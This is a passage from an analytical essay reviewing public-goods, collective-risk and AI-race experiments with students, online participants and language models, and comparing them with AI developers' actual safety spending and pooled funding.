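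Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the same game without punishment and ten rounds with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten points to the same person cost 30.

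Even mild punishment can deter free riding in this game. If three members give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24. If the other three each assign the free rider one punishment point, each pays one token and the free rider's earnings fall to 30.8, less than the 32 each member would have earned if all four had given everything.

A selfish player would not spend even that one token on punishment. For 72 of the students, the computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so punishers could expect hardly any benefit if a free rider later contributed more. Equilibrium theory therefore predicts no punishment and no contributions.

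The students punished free riders anyway, and did so more heavily the further a free rider's contribution fell below those of the cooperators. In the reshuffled groups, the students contributed 58 percent of their tokens on average when punishment was possible, two to four times as much as in the rounds without it, where contributions fell close to zero. But punishment destroys money. In the example above, the three punishers spend 3 tokens to take 13.2 from the free rider, so higher contributions do not necessarily leave the group richer.

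People sometimes also punish those who contribute. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared participants from 16 places around the world in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some places, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some, punishing high contributors was common enough to cancel the benefit of punishment.

Revenge is one possible motive, and it may be a bigger problem among developers than in the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter never told players who had punished them, so anyone who wanted to retaliate had to guess whom to target. A company that loses a contract or faces an investigation can often work out which rival was responsible.

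### Reaching a target together

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the collective-risk game to the laboratory in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common account, and the group's target was €120, or €20 each. If the group reached the target, the students kept whatever they had not given. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

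*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) derives the equilibria of this game. As in the five-developer threshold game, everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at all three levels of risk. Raising exactly €120 is also an equilibrium if no player gives more than the risk multiplied by €40. At a risk of 90 percent, a player can therefore give up to €36. At 50 percent, only the equal split meets this condition, and at 10 percent no equilibrium reaches the target.

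| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each expects if nobody gives | Can the target be reached in equilibrium? | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | Yes, only with equal shares | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | No | 0 of 10 |

The results fit the theory fairly well. At 10 percent, groups would have wasted money by reaching the target, and at 50 percent they had nothing to gain on average. At 90 percent, theory allows both success and failure, and half the groups succeeded.

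The failures at 90 percent risk were expensive because those groups only just missed the target. If a group raises €118, its members have about €20 each left and a 90 percent chance of losing it, so they can expect about €2, compared with €4 if nobody had given anything. A group that cannot reach its target does better to find out early, but this is difficult when players hold back in the hope that others will pay more.

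### When nobody knows the target

Everyone in that experiment knew that €120 was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know how much is enough, or how bad failure would be.

Four hundred students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each student lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

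When the threshold is known, a student's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the others buy 135, a student who buys only 14 saves about €1 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, so the student is better off buying the last chip.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In that range, an extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Together with the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Since a chip costs €1, buying one benefits the group but loses the buyer money, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

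| What the students did not know | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference, but all 20 groups that didn't know the threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

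About 30 percent of the students who did not know the threshold bought nothing, but a slightly larger group bought all ten cheap chips and no others. A developer might similarly take the inexpensive safety measures and leave out those that would slow it down.

Students were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with about a fifth of those who did not. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each had one member who bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, so a single person can make an agreement fail if it has no safety margin.

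AI developers are closer to the students who didn't know the threshold. Research could help, but it might have to reduce the uncertainty greatly. With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth buying for a student's own benefit only if the range of possible thresholds is at most about 15 chips wide, instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives in other ways. For example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

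### Rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added unequal wealth to the 50 percent version of the collective-risk game. They put 240 students into groups of six. A computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, each student gave €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three students gave €4 a round and three gave nothing, which left three poor players with €28 each and three rich players with €40 each. Every group had €36 in its account when the students began choosing their own contributions. In half the groups, students could announce twice during the game how much they planned to give.

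| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Even the equal groups without announcements succeeded more often than groups facing the same risk in the 2008 experiment, where one in ten did. This is probably because students could not recover the money the computer had already contributed for them. A student with €34 left could expect to keep €17 by giving nothing more, or €20 if the group split the remaining cost equally. In the 2008 experiment, giving nothing and splitting the cost equally were both worth €20.

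In the unequal groups, the poorer half of the players gained nothing on average from equal contributions. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14, which is also what the poor could expect if nobody gave any more. Like the developer with the smallest stake in the rising-cost game, the poor players needed a better deal. If the rich gave a total of €20 each over the remaining rounds and the poor gave €8 each, everyone would end with €20.

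Successful groups did almost exactly this, even when they could not make announcements. In the groups that failed, the rich gave an average of about €13 over the whole game and the poor gave about €18, including the money the computer had taken from them. Ninety percent of the poor agreed that the rich should pay more in the rounds they controlled, compared with 62 percent of the rich.

Tavoni and colleagues stress the importance of early leadership by rich players. In the first three rounds they controlled, rich players gave €9.83 each in groups that went on to succeed and €6.67 each in groups that failed. The larger contributions may have encouraged the other players, but they also put the successful groups about €9.50 closer to the target. That is about a third of the €27 by which the failing groups missed it. The rich players who led were also not chosen at random, so they may simply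 have been in more cooperative groups.

The samples are also small. If inequality had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as five successes against two about one time in six. The evidence that announcements help is somewhat better. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 18.

Later experiments also found that poorer players can carry too much of the burden. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 percent version of the game and compared it with one in which players started with between €20 and €60. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. This is the opposite of Olson's claim that small players exploit large ones. Rich players have more to lose in these games,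 so a selfish rich player should be willing to pay more, but poorer players evidently do not always insist on it.

Unequal players may also take longer to agree. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a study of two players with different starting wealth. The players began with mismatched expectations of each other, which delayed coordination, but they still clearly preferred fair outcomes.

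### When inequality helps

Differences in productivity matter as well as differences in wealth. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) recruited 436 people online and paired them for a repeated game in which one player's contributions could be more productive than the other's. In each round, the pair received 100 tokens between them. Every token a player gave was multiplied by that player's productivity, and the two players split the proceeds equally. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds and then had a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

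| | Tokens of players A and B | Productivity of A and B | Each ends the round with if both give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 |
| Unequal wealth | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.5 |

Pairs gained the most from the game when the richer player was also the more productive one. Cooperation quickly broke down if the richer player was less productive.

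The payoffs explain much of this. With misaligned inequality, the rich player starts a round with 75 tokens and would end it with 72.5 if both players gave everything, so threatening to end cooperation has no effect. With aligned inequality, both players gain from full cooperation. The rich player also loses only 0.05 on each token it gives, compared with 0.35 for a rich player whose productivity is 1.3.

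Aligned inequality has an advantage partly because the more productive players hold more of the tokens, but the players also behaved differently. With aligned inequality, most rich players gave the same share of their tokens as their partners did, so if the poor player gave everything, the rich player did too. With misaligned inequality, rich players often matched only the number of tokens their partners gave, which meant giving 25 out of 75.

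Hauser and colleagues also show that too much inequality always prevents full cooperation, because if one player has nearly everything, the other has too little to offer in return. For players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, their formula implies that cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 69 of the 100 tokens.

If developers behave in the same way, the outcome depends on whether those with the most resources are also the best at turning them into safety. A rich developer with a weak safety team would be an example of the misaligned case. Moving resources to a more capable developer could then help, since the neutrality theorem does not apply when developers differ in how well they turn resources into safety. However, the experiment had only two players per game and no threshold, so it does not show how the same inequality would affect several developers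 that must reach a target together.

### Encouragement from players and AI assistants

Besides announcing planned contributions, players can influence one another by sharing their mood and expectations. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), this improved results in a collective-risk game, even in culturally mixed groups. It helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

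In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could have a similar effect. They recruited 1,283 people online for 307 games, with up to five players each. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and had to give an average of six. If they gave less, they had an 80 percent chance of losing their remaining tokens for that round. In some groups, each player made an initial choice, chatted with an assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final decision.

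Assistants that argued for cooperation raised contributions and made groups more successful, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for giving less had a larger and longer-lasting effect, especially when they tailored their arguments to the player.

Conditional cooperation may explain the difference. If most people give slightly less than others do, an early increase in contributions will shrink over time, while an early drop will give everyone a reason to cut back further. However, participants could earn a bonus of at most $2.50 from the whole game, and people might be harder to dissuade from contributing if they stood to lose more from failure.

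### Organisations, large stakes and a prize

Nearly all of these experiments study people who decide for themselves, while a company's decisions depend on executives, a board and investors. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to the company's situation because representatives play the collective-risk game for their groups, which can re-elect them or vote them out. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version in which 18 players, in six "countries" of three, play three games of ten rounds each.

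Groups tended to choose representatives who used extortion, which in this game means paying less than a fair share and leaving the others to make up the difference. The others may do so because failure would cost them more. Investors might favour the same kind of chief executive, so experiments with individuals could overstate how willing companies are to share costs equally.

The stakes were also small. Students earned an average of about $21 in the experiment with contribution tables and $32 in the one with punishment, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Larger stakes could increase or reduce cooperation, because success would be worth more if it prevented a catastrophe, but real safety measures also cost far more. Participants had an advantage over developers because they usually learned exactly what each member of their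 group had given.

None of these games has a prize for being first. Suppose the game with the €120 target also paid a prize to whoever had the most money left. Tied players would split the prize, and no one would get it if the disaster happened. If all six players gave €20, each would get a sixth of the prize. If one player gave nothing instead, the group would miss its target, but that player would win the whole prize if the disaster did not happen.

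At a risk of 50 percent, any prize would make this gamble worthwhile. At 75 percent, the prize would have to be more than €120, or three times what each player started with. Above about 83 percent, no prize would be large enough, because the chance of avoiding the disaster would be smaller than the one-sixth share of the prize a player could have by cooperating. A prize would therefore do the most damage at moderate risk, where most groups in the original experiment failed even without one.

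## AI-race games played by people and by language models

Unlike the experiments with a common fund or a shared target, the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had a prize for being first and no shared loss.

### A race with a private risk

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them at random. Each person ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were the same as in the original race model, ranging from 0.6 units for a safe player with an unsafe rival to 2.4 for an unsafe player with a safe one.

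From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

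The table gives the expected payoffs if both players choose one course for a whole race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a safe rival (*T*) | Both safe (*R*) | Both unsafe (*P*) | Safe against an unsafe rival (*S*) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | No dilemma |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

In the 60 percent group, playing safe is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 68 percent likely to play safe too. In the 90 percent group, it is the better choice even if the rival is only 3 percent likely to do so. By this calculation, people should be far more cautious in the 90 percent group.

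Players can also switch between safe and unsafe play during the race, and a single unsafe round can be enough to win. Suppose one player is always safe and the other is unsafe once and safe for the remaining eight rounds. The second player wins by half a step. Even if the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, the second player's chance is only 10 percent, so that player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

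As in the original race model, unsafe choices endanger only the player who makes them, so nobody can free ride on a rival's caution. The experiment therefore tests how people behave when they compete for a prize, not whether they would contribute to reducing a shared danger. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment also cannot measure how much the competition adds to their risk-taking.

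### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han published their hypotheses before they collected data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude toward risk to predict unsafe play. To measure this attitude, they first had each participant choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70 units.

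The data supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. They played unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had played unsafe that often had about a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. People in this group played unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The 10 percent group also played months after the other two, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with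 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group.

Fernández Domingos and Han made their other findings through exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent's last move was unsafe. A player who would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move by the opponent would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one.

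This looks like the conditional cooperation in the common-fund experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker than that figure suggests. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the association is less than half as strong as in the comparable regression without these baselines, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The baselines may remove part of a real response, since the players' early moves help set them. A player's first choice also predicts later unsafe play, but only weakly once the regression includes the other patterns.

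The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain still. If both players were safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe. If a player who was level did so half the time, a player one step behind would do so about 57 percent of the time. But among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those ahead were more likely to stay unsafe. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often. One reason may be that people who often play unsafe tend to get ahead, which would hide any effect of falling behind. The data cannot settle this, because players were not randomly assigned to be ahead or behind.

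### Four strategies and a lot of noise

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. Earlier AI-race models usually left out this last strategy.

When players strongly prefer to copy higher earners, the best strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, always playing unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then copy. Starting safe succeeds at 90 percent because, against an unsafe opponent, a player who starts safe and then copies stays half a step behind for the whole race and so never risks a setback. In a nine-round race, that player keeps 16.6 units, compared with an expected 6.8 for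 one who is unsafe from the start and ties. Losing on purpose is therefore the better choice when the risk is high enough, but it would not be if a winner's disaster also hurt the loser.

Always playing safe is never an equilibrium in this model, because of the single unsafe move that wins the race at little risk.

With strong imitation, the model predicts that players will be unsafe 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People showed no such drop between 60 and 90 percent risk. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and have players pick a strategy at random one time in 20. They set *λ* to 0.01 in the copying rule described earlier, which gives a player only a 52.5 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more.

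A model this noisy can match the data without explaining much. If players chose among the four strategies at random, they would play unsafe half the time at every level of risk, and the actual rates were 56 to 64 percent. The model correctly predicted more unsafe play at 10 percent risk before the researchers collected those data, which gives it some support, although many simpler models would predict the same.

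### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this race. In the two-company version, each of seven models played against a copy of itself. Before every move, the model received a prompt with the maximum risk, the current state of the race and the previous moves. In the basic version, the prompt did not describe the company's character.

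The table shows the share of unsafe moves for the five models with a full breakdown by risk. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round on | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
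| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models did not. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 was safer on average, with 22 percent of its moves unsafe over the first five rounds. Some models responded more strongly to the size of the risk than people did.

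GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages, but its choices followed a different pattern. The opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people in the experiment did next, but one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that clearly shared the human pattern, even though it played unsafe much less often.

Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The people used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. They conclude that people are more diverse than the models. However, they compare hundreds of different people with repeated runs of one model, and a single person who played 60 times might look just as uniform.

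Instructions also had a strong effect, and for the two OpenAI models it was far larger than the effect of the risk itself. Pham and colleagues added a sentence that described the company's executive on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in the race may therefore depend more on its prompt than on any preference of its own. In the experiment with people, a person's own attitude to risk made almost no difference.

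Models may also play without following the game properly. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. The choice of story changed the share of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe. Larger models may follow the game better, but the paper does not report the same test for them.

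Two of the models also played versions of the game with three, four and five companies. These versions extend the two-company payoff rule so that each company's sales depend on how many of its rivals are unsafe.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither row rises steadily, although the evolutionary models predict that safety becomes harder to sustain as competitors join. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe much more often here than in the two-company races, where it did so about 55 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not design the two sets of races to match, so the extra competitors may not explain the difference.

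In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With a prompt that encouraged risk-taking, the pattern reversed, and leaders played unsafe 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that companies already playing unsafe had moved into the lead. The human results on race position are hard to interpret for the same reason.

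### Whether models adjust to their partners

The race tests how models respond to a rival, but it doesn't test whether they share the cost of avoiding a common loss. Huynh and colleagues tested cost-sharing by having five models play the €120 collective-risk game, with the risk of loss ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive level of risk, usually about the equal share of 20. Human groups in the original experiment, by contrast, did much better at high risk. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could not help anyone, so the models' steady contributions are not clear evidence of cooperation.

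Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five scripted partners that always gave nothing or always gave the maximum. The group could not reach the target in the first case and would reach it without the model's help in the second, so the model's best choice in both was to give nothing. The table shows how many of its 40 units each model contributed.

| Model | Zero risk, with copies of itself | Partners give nothing | Partners give the maximum |
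|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Most of the models responded to their partners, but in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more to generous partners, as a human conditional cooperator would. GPT-5.6 Luna held back when its partners were generous and let them contribute instead. Qwen3-235B gave the most when its partners gave nothing.

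The models did not know that their partners were following a script, so it made sense to contribute at first and see what happened. This cannot explain contributions after the outcome was certain. Grok 4.20 gave about 16 units after its generous partners had reached the target, and Qwen3-235B gave about 12 after the target had become impossible to reach. Arithmetic mistakes may partly explain this, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

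When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly whether contributing or holding back was worth more at a given risk, but in the game they contributed about the same at low and high risk. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most models contributed much less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

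An agreement to pay exactly enough to reach the target can fail because of one member, as with the students who knew the threshold. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each consistently paying an equal share, always reached the target. When one of them was replaced with a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that paid slightly more than necessary could make up for the shortfall.

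Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate users copying whichever model earned more. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave less than the other models in its group. At 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when users picked a model at random. In a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. These simulations, based on measured behaviour, give some support to the earlier argument that imitation erodes cooperation when everyone belongs to the same group.

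### Role-playing companies and governments

In both kinds of game, the designers decide the possible moves in advance, while role-play lets the players invent more of them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it invents itself and divides its research capacity among projects, including safety. Teams can keep their plans secret. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

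The companies in these games often tried to get others to pay for safety or share its cost. Those racing for the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the very end or urged governments to fund it or organise joint funding. Near the end, they rushed to put research capacity into the missing safety work and encouraged others to do the same. In public, they stressed the importance of safety.

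Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to expect that companies and states will not contribute equally to safety research. They still think it worthwhile for some to fund shared research even if others free ride on it, because some developers might otherwise reach the end of a race with far less safety knowledge than their rivals, and by then there may be no time to share it. In almost every game, at least one team took on the role of promoting safety.

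No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

These observations are suggestive, but the game's design probably produced some of them. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to comply or defect, which drew attention to cheating. Teams often built the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had little reason to wait because no turns remained. The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early.

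The reporting adds to the uncertainty. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and later wrote up their own impressions. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper mostly uses words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell, for example, in how many games companies sought public funding.

### What each kind of player can tell us about developers

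Experiments with students and online participants are most useful for testing whether one condition changes behaviour, because researchers can assign the condition at random. One such experimental finding is that an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation, which might hold for developers even if their overall level of cooperation differs from that of students. The evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe move is weaker, because researchers did not assign the rivals' moves. They could do so by pairing people with scripted rivals, as Huynh and colleagues did with models.

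Like most participants in the earlier experiments, players in the race saw exactly what their rival had done. Developers cannot see a rival's cuts in safety, so they might react less to real cuts and more to false rumours.

The people who played Intelligence Rising knew more about AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. This makes them good at suggesting moves that simpler games leave out, such as asking a government to pay. But their choices are not good evidence of how often a real company would make such moves, because most were not executives and none had a company's money at stake. Many came from groups already worried about AI risk, which makes their refusal to delay a release more striking.

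Language models are poor substitutes for the people who run AI companies, because different models play so differently. Testing only GPT-5-nano would suggest that competition hardly tempts companies to take risks, while testing only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would suggest the opposite. Models are still a cheap way to find faults in a game's design before people play it. Their play is also direct evidence about AI agents that might one day manage a company's research budget or negotiate with a rival's agents. A sentence in the prompt could affect such agents' choices more than competition does.

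None of these players has faced a game that separates the effect of a prize on a developer's choices from the effect of a shared loss. The race has a prize and no shared loss, the collective-risk game has a shared loss and no prize, and Intelligence Rising has both but doesn't vary either one alone. Researchers could make a small change to the race experiment so that, in half of the pairs, a winner's setback also wipes out the loser's earnings. If half of the pairs in each group also played without a prize, researchers could measure how much unsafe play comes from the prize and how much from ignoring the harm to others.

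## What AI developers and states have paid and promised

AI developers have large sums of money and their market positions at stake, unlike most players in these games. They also decide what the public learns about their choices, and they have said much more about their intentions than about their spending.

### What developers say they spend

OpenAI made the best-known spending promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving its 20 percent. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no yearly amounts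 and named no outside auditor, so outsiders cannot work out the shortfall.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the full promised amount would be 2 percent of the total at the end.

OpenAI gave another figure of about 20 percent in August 2026, this time for the extra computing power that its new safety monitoring needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is presumably 20 percent of the computing power used for the work that OpenAI monitors, not for everything it runs. If the monitored work took 10 percent of its chips, monitoring would take another 2 percent. Neither 20 percent figure can replace the 5 percent safety share that Gan had to assume.

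According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work within a few months, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and was moving more than 100 others. Such transfers are better evidence of sacrifice than new hiring, because they take people away from work that brings in sales or improves the next model. But they don't show what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety unless we also know how many already did.

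Some of this work also benefits Anthropic directly. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Better security protects everyone by making it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Only part of the cost is therefore a contribution to others, as with NATO members' spending on their armies.

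Outsiders estimate contributions to AI safety by counting papers or staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 percent of AI research papers published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. In 2025, Stephen McAleese added up estimated staff numbers for each organisation and estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety. Paper counts miss unpublished work inside companies, and staff counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher, which might or might not include an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about bombs. Neither method measures computing power or delay, which may be the most expensive contributions.

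### Money and research that companies pool

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, started an AI Safety Fund that October with more than $10 million for independent research. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The announcement didn't list each donor's contribution. If the four companies had paid the whole $10 million in equal parts, each would have given $2.5 million.

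Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress. The Brockmans' donation was two and a half times the AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million. OpenAI said that they gave the money in a personal capacity, and someone can consistently want some safety rules and oppose others.

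A free-rider model would predict small pooled funds, but companies have other reasons to keep safety research in-house. Their own staff can work on unreleased models, and the company keeps control of any result that also improves capability. A small pooled fund is therefore weak evidence that its members spend little on safety.

Developers also contribute in kind. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Free riding is harder in a direct exchange between two companies than in a common fund, because each can see what it receives and stop contributing if the other does. Once the companies publish the results, however, every other developer can learn from them without contributing.

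### What antitrust law allows

Competitors can cooperate on safety research more easily than on slowing down. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output. A pact to delay training or releases could be treated as one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

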